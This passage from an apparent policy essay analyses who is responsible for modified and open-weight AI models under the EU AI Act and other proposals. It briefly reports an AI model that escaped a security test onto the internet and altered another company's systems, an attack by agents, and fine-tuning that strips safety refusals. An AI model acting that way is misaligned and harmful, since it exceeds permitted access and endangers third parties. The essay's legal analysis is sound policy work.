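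A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr's 2026 paper for CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer much like the supermarket. Suppose the integrator in Rotterdam assessed its tool only for ranking outside applicants for junior shop jobs.

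| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The supermarket also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis | Probably |
| The supermarket uses it for every vacancy, including senior jobs | Unclear |
| The supermarket regularly retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear; its accuracy may shift for some groups |
| The supermarket lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear; no code or training data has changed |
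| The integrator replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Depends on whether the original assessment allowed for it |

The integrator remains the provider after replacing the model, but it may have to assess the tool again. EU guidance on product rules lets it skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

Much therefore depends on what the integrator's first assessment covered. If the integrator planned and tested for yearly retraining, its customers can probably retrain the tool without becoming providers. If it assessed only the version it shipped, customers who retrain the tool risk becoming providers.

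The test also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of a ward alarm. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores as planned, this is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm may then work less well even though nobody has changed it, and Article 25 does not make anyone newly responsible for the combination.

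### Changing only the purpose

A system's purpose can change without any technical work. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department screens a few candidates with ChatGPT, even if people check the results. Schnurr finds milder uses, such as asking a chatbot to summarise CVs, harder to classify, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

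The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems offer a way to separate these cases. According to Mayer Brown, pointing a recruiter to relevant information can count as a preparatory task under the guidelines, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot. A plain summary of a CV would therefore usually qualify as preparatory, while a ranking would not. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI agent that ranks candidates as one step in a broader task, because nobody has decided to use it for recruitment.

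### What the first provider must hand over

After any of these changes, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Article 25(2), in the amended text published by the European Commission, lists what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways the system can fail
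- targeted technical access, including for testing

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair if the provider makes a program for sorting holiday photos and a customer uses it for police work. But the developer of a general chatbot could put the same restriction in its standard terms, even if it knew HR departments were using the chatbot to screen candidates. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify what form the restriction must take and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

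It is also unclear how the exemption fits with Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers and contains no similar exemption. A developer that has ruled out high-risk uses might still have to help when someone builds its system into a high-risk product. The Act also does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so the provider may not know that another company has taken over its role.

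### One third of the original computation

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider, so the European Commission set out its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

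For many dense language models, meaning models that use all their parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), the Commission accepts this estimate:

Training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, plus four to work out how to adjust the model.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Another firm then fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels.

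| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Threshold for the modifier | One third of the original | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^19 |

The threshold is 500,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the firm would have to train on five trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to reach it. If the firm trained on the hundred novels ten times, the threshold would still be 50,000 times the computation used.

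If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the developer used, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. These fallback values can be much stricter. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, the normal limit would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 90 times lower. A developer that keeps its training figures secret could therefore cause a customer to count as a provider, though only if the customer had done far more training than in the example.

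A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

### Why the Commission measures computation

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and integrators need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which matters for the duties on copyright and training summaries. The original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risks.

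The threshold is a fraction because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed limit would treat two firms differently for doing similar work on models of different sizes. Computation is also fairly easy to estimate, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. In its answers to common questions, it adds that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which lets most firms build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

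Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026, probably meets the test. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and is on the EU market, Cursor should be its provider.

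### Small changes with large effects

The amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. A small amount of malicious training data can also do serious damage. A firm can even change what a model does without any training, by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new documents, and a threshold based on training computation does not cover these changes. In aviation, by contrast, whether a firm needs a supplemental type certificate depends on how its change affects the aircraft, regardless of how much work the change took.

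The rules for high-risk systems cover part of this gap. If the four people in Leeds sold their drug-dose system to a hospital in Dublin, they would be far below the one-third threshold, so they would not become the model's provider. But they would be the provider of the dosing system, which would probably be high-risk as a medical device, so they would have to assess it once the high-risk duties apply.

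Hacker and Holweg also describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and turns it into a chatbot. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the original developer did not do the fine-tuning. They conclude that the organisation should count as a provider, since otherwise nobody would have to assess the new risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, it would normally be too far below the threshold to count as one. Hate speech laws might still apply to the chatbot's output, but they would not require anyone to test the chatbot beforehand.

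The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a model whose modification falls below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The original provider may then have to update its documentation for changes it never made. Modifiers have no duty to tell the provider about their changes, so Orrick advises developers to require this by contract, along with a right to audit the modifier and compensation for any fines the modifier causes. A developer with a few licensed customers could do this fairly easily.

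Firms might also stay below the threshold by modifying a model in stages. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one firm's successive modifications count together toward it, and advises firms to keep a running total.

Two firms can also pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP together when neither does alone. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above the threshold, but the second firm has used less than a third of the original computation. Hacker and Holweg describe an earlier draft of the guidelines that would have made the second firm a provider in this case, to prevent companies from avoiding the safety duties by splitting up the training. The Commission did not keep that rule in the final section on modifiers.

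### Fine-tuning through a host's interface

It can be hard to tell who has modified a hosted model. A customer might upload examples through the host's interface, while the training runs on the host's computers, which also store the new weights. The Commission says in a footnote that this needs a case-by-case assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

A developer that hosts its own model may therefore count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data. The one-third threshold would then be irrelevant, because the Commission treats any further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's existing duties would also cover the customer's version.

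This result makes sense for safety testing. The developer can screen the uploaded data, run the same tests on thousands of customers' versions, and switch off any version that fails. But the customer knows things the developer does not, such as that nearly all its patient records came from adults. The developer could require customers to provide such information before it accepts their data. The benefit of this result would be much greater for systemic-risk models, because providers of other models have no general duty to test for safety.

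Composer 2 shows how a third company can complicate the question. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a hosted training platform run by Fireworks AI. Fireworks' computers presumably held the weights during training, while Cursor decided how to train the model and sold the result. If physically holding the weights made a company the modifier, Fireworks would qualify, even though it was supplying a service to Cursor. The Act's definition of a provider more sensibly points to Cursor, which sells the model under its own name.

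### Other ways to assign responsibility

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with its own duties. Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and modified versions from posing unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm.

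The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered the 400-billion-parameter model above. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the Californian and European thresholds for modifiers are nearly the same. At 10^27, the European threshold rises to about 3.3 × 10^26, while the Californian one would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

SB 1047 would have given developers a strong reason to make their safeguards hard to remove. Critics objected that it would also have made developers responsible for changes by strangers. That concern was reasonable for models that people could download, but much less so for hosted models, because the host can refuse or reverse a modification.

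Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would put more responsibility on the fine-tuner. Zhang argues that the law treats fine-tuning as ordinary use, even though it can change what a model does, the risks it creates and the uses it suits. Under the proposed "capability reconfiguration liability", liability would depend on who could control the change. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for its data, and be responsible for new abilities that were objectively foreseeable. It would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

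The proposal fits the Leeds firm well, since a competent fine-tuner should foresee that a model trained on adults' records may give bad advice about children. But a firm of four people probably could not pay much compensation after an accident. Zhang thinks EU law has begun to adopt this approach through its rule on substantial modification. That is true for high-risk systems, but most fine-tuners of general-purpose models fall below the one-third threshold and so do not count as providers.

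Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if the change were substantial under either test. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally count as substantial, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might.

This kind of scan should catch obviously dangerous data, but it is less likely to predict emergent misalignment, because the person fine-tuning the model does not expect it. Finding that problem requires testing the finished model. Hacker and Holweg consider requiring every fine-tuner to run thorough tests, but think this would be too demanding for many small firms. Requiring developers to supply their own safety tests for modifiers to rerun would be more realistic.

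Lawmakers could also look at what the modified model can do. A template bill for American states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, defines a frontier model partly by abilities that come from later fine-tuning, however little computation the fine-tuning took. This could bring a modified model within the law, but lawmakers would still need a rule on whether the developer or the fine-tuner is responsible for it.

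For high-risk systems, Schnurr recommends that the Commission explain "substantial modification" with general criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count. The guidance would cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and human oversight. EU regulators already publish similar examples for medical software.

Schnurr also warns that a very broad definition could discourage firms from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the wider project and would benefit from a narrow definition, but the concern is still valid because a hospital should not have to delay a security fix for a full reassessment. To stop firms from making a major change through many small ones, Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of their combined effect.

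The Commission could use the same approach for general-purpose models. Its list could include fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons, even if the fine-tuning used only a few thousand examples.

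## Who is responsible for a model whose weights anyone can download?

Moonshot AI can identify Cursor as the company that modified its Kimi K2.5 model to build Composer 2, but it cannot identify most of the people who download the model's weights. Like any developer that publishes weights, it cannot monitor, correct or withdraw copies once they have been downloaded. It also cannot count them, because a repository's download counter does not record copies that users pass to one another.

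The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* called these losses permanent and added that users can remove a published model's safeguards.

The developer's loss of control also benefits honest users. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that its customers run themselves. The bank in the earlier example risked having its hosted model replaced overnight, but it could keep an open-weight model exactly as its integrator had tested it.

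### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI found that the best open-weight models did about as well on its cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used different tests in October, so its result does not show that the gap has widened again.

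The gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures are based on public release dates, and the developers of closed models may have reached the same level earlier in private. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

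AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Open-weight models already have considerable cyber abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's testing centre, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

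### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In between, American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, opposes such restrictions. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both mainly sell closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

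The signatories argue that open-weight models lower prices, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to run legitimate ones. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

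Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's argument is stronger for computer security, where a supplier can send a fix to millions of machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents.

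Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The signatories and Amodei both reject a ban, but they disagree about what a developer must do before publishing a model's weights. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Unless a worrying test result counts as a demonstration, such protections would come too late, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

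The US government debated a ban but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It has since started a voluntary safety review of advanced models, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) criticises this in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

### Five candidates

Suppose a developer in Toronto publishes a capable model through a repository, and a cloud company in Ohio sells access to it. A security firm in Lyon fine-tunes the model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, then publishes its own version. An unknown person downloads that version and uses it to attack a clinic.

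| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Money | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that releases the model | Complete before release, none over copies afterwards | Can test the model's abilities; does not know the users | Usually ample for a frontier model | Has a name and address, perhaps abroad |
| Repository | Can refuse or delete a file on its own site | Sees the file, not its use | Enough to test some models, not all | Good |
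| Host | Can cut off its own customers | Sees accounts, payments and requests | Usually ample | Good for large hosts |
| Fine-tuner | Complete over its own version until it publishes | Knows its data; may not know what else has changed | Often limited | Good for a firm, poor for an anonymous uploader |
| End user | Complete over one copy | Knows what the copy is for | Needs none to refrain from an attack | None while anonymous |

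The repository is easy to find, but it holds too many models to examine each one closely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models. A repository could concentrate on the largest, since some of the ten most popular were about 400 times the size of others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but using it would make the number of models to examine manageable. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission treats the company that develops and uploads a model as its provider, rather than the repository that stores it.

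The firm in Lyon is in much the same position as the developer. It could have tested its version and kept it private, but it lost that choice when it published. Özcan and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuner can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss this. The firm is unlikely to count as a provider of the model under EU law, because its changes would almost certainly fall below the one-third threshold.

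The attacker had the most control at the end, and is the only person in the table whom no regulator can find. A regulator could easily find the Ohio company, but the attacker was never its customer.

### Duties on whoever sells access

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that regulators should focus on firms that provide access to models. These firms may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they can see customers' sign-ups, payments and request patterns.

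Stout's main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Anthropic discovered that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is evidence that a host can detect misuse, but also that it can miss a lot first. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic could cut those customers off completely. It also had a commercial reason to look for them, since they were copying its product.

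A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has less power to stop misuse, and less reason to look for it, than a developer that hosts its own. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights, seven providers already offered the model through one marketplace, mostly at the same price. A customer banned by one provider could have gone to another, so a duty on hosts would have to apply to all of them, and they would need a lawful way to warn each other.

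Hosts matter most when a model is too large to run at home. The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and few people own a computer that could run them. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. It also gives an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in 2026. These figures suggest that a new ability is available in open-weight models for roughly eight months before people can run it at home. Duties on hosts would be most useful in those months.

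They would still leave a gap, because a criminal could rent bare servers and run the model there without the server company seeing the requests.

### Duties before release

The other main proposal puts a duty on the developer while it still controls the model. MacCarthy wants the US government's safety review to cover open-weight models and cites a case at Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues persuasively that this plan is no reason to test the new version less thoroughly.

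Tests of a model with downloadable weights should measure what it can do without its safeguards, because users can remove them. If the model is dangerous in that state, the developer can keep the weights and host the model instead. UK AISI and CAISI already did something similar when they compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, switching off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. MacCarthy responds differently to the common objection that removable safeguards make tests pointless, replying that closed models can lose their safeguards too. That reply is weak, since the host of a closed model can usually refuse or reverse the change.

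In *Responsibility follows control*, written for dri.es in July 2026, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a model. He would require developers to test their models, but would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought it was only a matter of time.

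The second condition would rarely allow a government to block any developer except the leading one, because people could download an equally capable model from someone else. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is 84 days behind the best Chinese one, so a release rule covering only American developers would currently restrict models weaker than those already available. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

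A duty to test a model can be useful even when a government cannot block its release. Hospitals and software companies could use the results to decide which attacks to prepare for. The developer would also have some reason to hesitate before publishing the model, since it would know what the tests had found.

A Washington Examiner opinion article opposes both requiring federal permission to publish weights and making developers liable indefinitely for what unknown people later build. The second objection does not apply to a duty the developer can complete before release. The Toronto developer could fully meet such a duty and still have no responsibility for the attack on the clinic.

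### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. A developer would give wider access only as it produces credible evidence that it can control the risks. It might begin with a hosted version, then give the weights to a few approved researchers, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious danger.

Releasing a model in stages can reveal faults that a single test would miss, because some faults appear only when many people use the model. The developer can also go back a stage, except from the last one, so the last stage needs much stronger evidence than the others.

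The difficulty is deciding what counts as enough evidence. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Company promises have not made up for the lack of a standard. Meta, for example, released an advanced series of open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

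### Software without a central developer

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) objects that technology laws often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what customers do with it. Open-source projects often have no such company. Slater thinks each participant's duties should depend on what that participant actually knows and controls.

His example is AB 1043, a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple can do this for iPhones, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had merely contributed code responsible for age checks.

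Legislators responded with a revised bill, AB 1856. It covers finished consumer products rather than components, and excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The objection is convincing for duties that continue after release, such as monitoring users, because there may be no one in an open-source project who can carry them out. It is much weaker against testing before release. The developer of a frontier model has the weights on computers it controls, and usually enough money to run tests, whatever licence it later chooses. If an AI law copied California's exemption, a company worth billions could avoid the duty by changing its licence. Slater writes that openness should not mean exemption from regulation.

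### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties. They do not have to keep a technical file for regulators, prepare information for integrators or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

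To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines set out which licence terms and business models are compatible with the exemption.

| Compatible | Not compatible |
|---|---|
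| Requiring users to credit the developer | Allowing only research or non-commercial use |
| Requiring modified versions to have comparable licence terms | Forbidding people to redistribute the model |
| Proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or rights | Requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users |
| Checking users' identity for security, without unfair discrimination | Collecting personal data for commercial gain |
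| Selling optional support or extra tools | Offering the model only on a paid or advertising-funded site |

Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission treats demands for a separate commercial licence as incompatible with it. Willison quotes a term in K3's licence that requires a business selling access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

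Yet that term has a safety benefit, because it requires large hosts to identify themselves to Moonshot, which could then warn them about a fault. The exemption favours licences that leave the developer with no list of hosts to warn. Identity checks could provide one, and the Commission allows them, but developers have little reason to add them voluntarily.

The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent and useful for research. Publishing the weights can replace some paperwork, because outsiders can examine the model themselves, but it does not make a dangerous ability safer. The provider of an open model that poses systemic risk therefore owes both the ordinary duties and the extra ones.

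Some of these duties are hard to carry out after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor, and instead emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to the firms that build on them. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop the provider from distributing the model, but the copy used against the clinic would still work.

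### When the only person in control is unknown

Criminal law applies to whoever attacks the clinic, but only after the attack, and only if the police can find them. Nobody else has a duty over that copy of the model. Lawmakers can still give duties to suppliers of what an attacker needs, or to operators of systems an attacker might target.

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that getting text from a model is not the main obstacle to making chemical or biological weapons. A would-be attacker also needs expertise, materials, equipment and access to a laboratory. A company that makes DNA to order operates from a known location and can check its orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model its customer used. This is a good argument for such checks but a weaker one against testing models, since a sufficiently capable model could supply some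 of the missing expertise.

For computer attacks, the equivalent duty would fall on software suppliers and on organisations like the clinic. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A supplier that delivers fixes sooner after they become public protects its customers without having to know who the attacker is. Emergency planning around chemical sites has a similar purpose.

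A duty on the developer before release can replace only part of what an operator does. A chemical operator can improve its safety measures whenever it learns something new, but the developer of an open-weight model can use only the evidence available at release to meet this duty, before anyone has built a product like the Leeds dosing system on the model.

The developer could keep a few duties after releasing the weights, such as accepting reports of faults and publishing warnings and corrected versions. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported weakness private while volunteers prepare a correction, then tells website owners to upgrade. Nobody can force them to upgrade, though a careful hospital would do it.

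A duty before release would be most useful for deciding which models can safely go without an operator. An open-weight model is in some ways like an orphan aircraft from its first day, even if its developer is still in business. That is acceptable for a model that can do little harm, but if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a pandemic virus, the developer should keep the weights and remain the operator.

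A model that is good at both attacking and defending networks is harder to judge. Its developer could give security staff at hospitals and software companies hosted access for six months before publishing the weights. But on current figures, another developer might well have published an equally capable model by then.

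## Who can be reached when the developer is in another country?

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, and most of the leading hosted ones come from the United States. A European regulator therefore usually has to deal with a foreign developer and cannot send an inspector to Beijing or San Francisco. It needs some power over the developer's sales, a company in Europe, or the computers the model needs.

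### Rules that follow the market

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2). The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list many ways of doing this, such as offering the model through an API or uploading it to a repository that Europeans can use. A company that uses its model only internally can also be covered, if the model's work is essential to a service the company sells.

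The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. If a firm in Toronto ranked job applicants for the Madrid supermarket and sent back only a list of names, the Act would cover the firm even though its software never left Canada.

These rules work best against companies with a lot of European business to lose. A developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU could ignore a fine. A regulator might also have difficulty discovering that a list of names came from an AI system in Toronto.

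### A representative in the EU

A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before putting the model on the market. The wording is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Springlex's *Article 22 Authorised representatives of providers of high-risk AI systems* has the matching rule for high-risk systems, which will matter once the postponed duties for those systems apply.

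A developer in Singapore might appoint a law firm in Dublin as its representative. The firm would have to check that the developer had prepared its technical file, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A provider that appoints nobody risks a fine, according to Friedl (2025), and regulators can restrict or ban its product. Friedl adds that representatives can be fined too, which gives the Dublin firm a reason to choose its clients carefully.

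The developer's representative is easy to reach but has no control over the model. Article 54, as reproduced by DATUREX, requires the representative to end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. This warns the regulator, but also leaves it without a local contact just when it needs one to follow up on the suspected breach.

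### Importers and the warehouse

In the AI Act, an importer is an EU company that puts an AI system on the market under a foreign company's name. Article 23 requires the importer of a high-risk system to check that the provider has assessed it, prepared the documents and appointed a representative. An importer with good reason to think the system breaks the rules must not sell it. This role is close to the carrier's in transport law. But if the supermarket subscribes to a Korean hiring tool directly through the maker's website, there is no importer to make these checks.

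EU product law has a more thorough rule for physical goods. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020, nobody may sell certain products, including toys and machinery, unless a company in the EU is responsible for them. This can be the manufacturer, an importer or a representative. If none of these is in the EU, the duty falls on the fulfilment company that stores and dispatches the goods. The responsible company's name must be on the product or its packaging. The company must also keep the safety documents available, warn the authorities about risks and help correct faults.

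The rule could cover a talking toy with an AI model inside, but it does not cover a general-purpose model sold on its own. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for models, making a European host or repository responsible if nobody else in the EU is. That rule would be harder to enforce because downloads do not pass through customs, where officers can stop a parcel with no responsible company on the label.

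### Leaving Europe out

The Commission's guidelines also cover developers that want to stay out of Europe entirely. Suppose the Singapore developer licenses its model to an integrator, which builds a hiring tool on it and sells the tool to the supermarket in Madrid.

Paragraph 57 applies if the integrator is in Rotterdam and receives the model there. In that case, the developer has put the model on the EU market and is the model's provider, and the integrator is the tool's provider.

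If the integrator is in Toronto, paragraph 58 applies, and the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the integrator sells the tool there, even though the developer has supplied nothing to anyone in Europe. Under paragraph 59, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including in other firms' products. If it has, the Toronto integrator becomes the provider of the model as well as the tool.

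The developer can therefore pass its duties to the downstream integrator with a sentence in its licence. The integrator would have to produce a technical file on training it did not carry out and a summary of data it has never seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the integrator would also have to test it for dangers such as help with weapons, possibly without access to the weights.

A developer that really stays out of Europe should not have to answer for a customer that breaks its licence, and the rule ensures that the model still has a provider. Regulation 10 of CDM 2015 does much the same for foreign building designs.

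The guidelines do not require the developer to enforce its exclusion, so it could forbid European use and still collect fees from integrators it knows sell to Europe. The Commission might decide that such an exclusion is not unequivocal, but it would be better to state that an exclusion counts only if the developer takes reasonable steps to enforce it. A developer that hosts its model could block European accounts and suspend integrators that sell in Europe. A developer of an open-weight model could do little more than put the exclusion in its licence.

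Whether the original developer remains the provider also depends on the wording of the licence. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU, but let them use products that other firms had built with the models. Because those terms don't exclude the European market, Meta would probably remain the provider under paragraph 59.

### Cloud firms, hosts and repositories

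A regulator that cannot reach the developer may be able to reach a company that rents computers to the developer, runs its model or stores its files. The usual proposal for companies that rent out computers or run developers' models is to make them check who their customers are.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. One condition requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must describe the buyer's checks to the government and list any planned remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.

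The case for customer checks is that large cloud companies are few, have known addresses and already need to know who pays them. A foreign developer that trains its model on rented computers depends on these companies, as does a criminal who downloads a model too large to run at home. Even if a check does not stop a crime, it leaves a record for the police.

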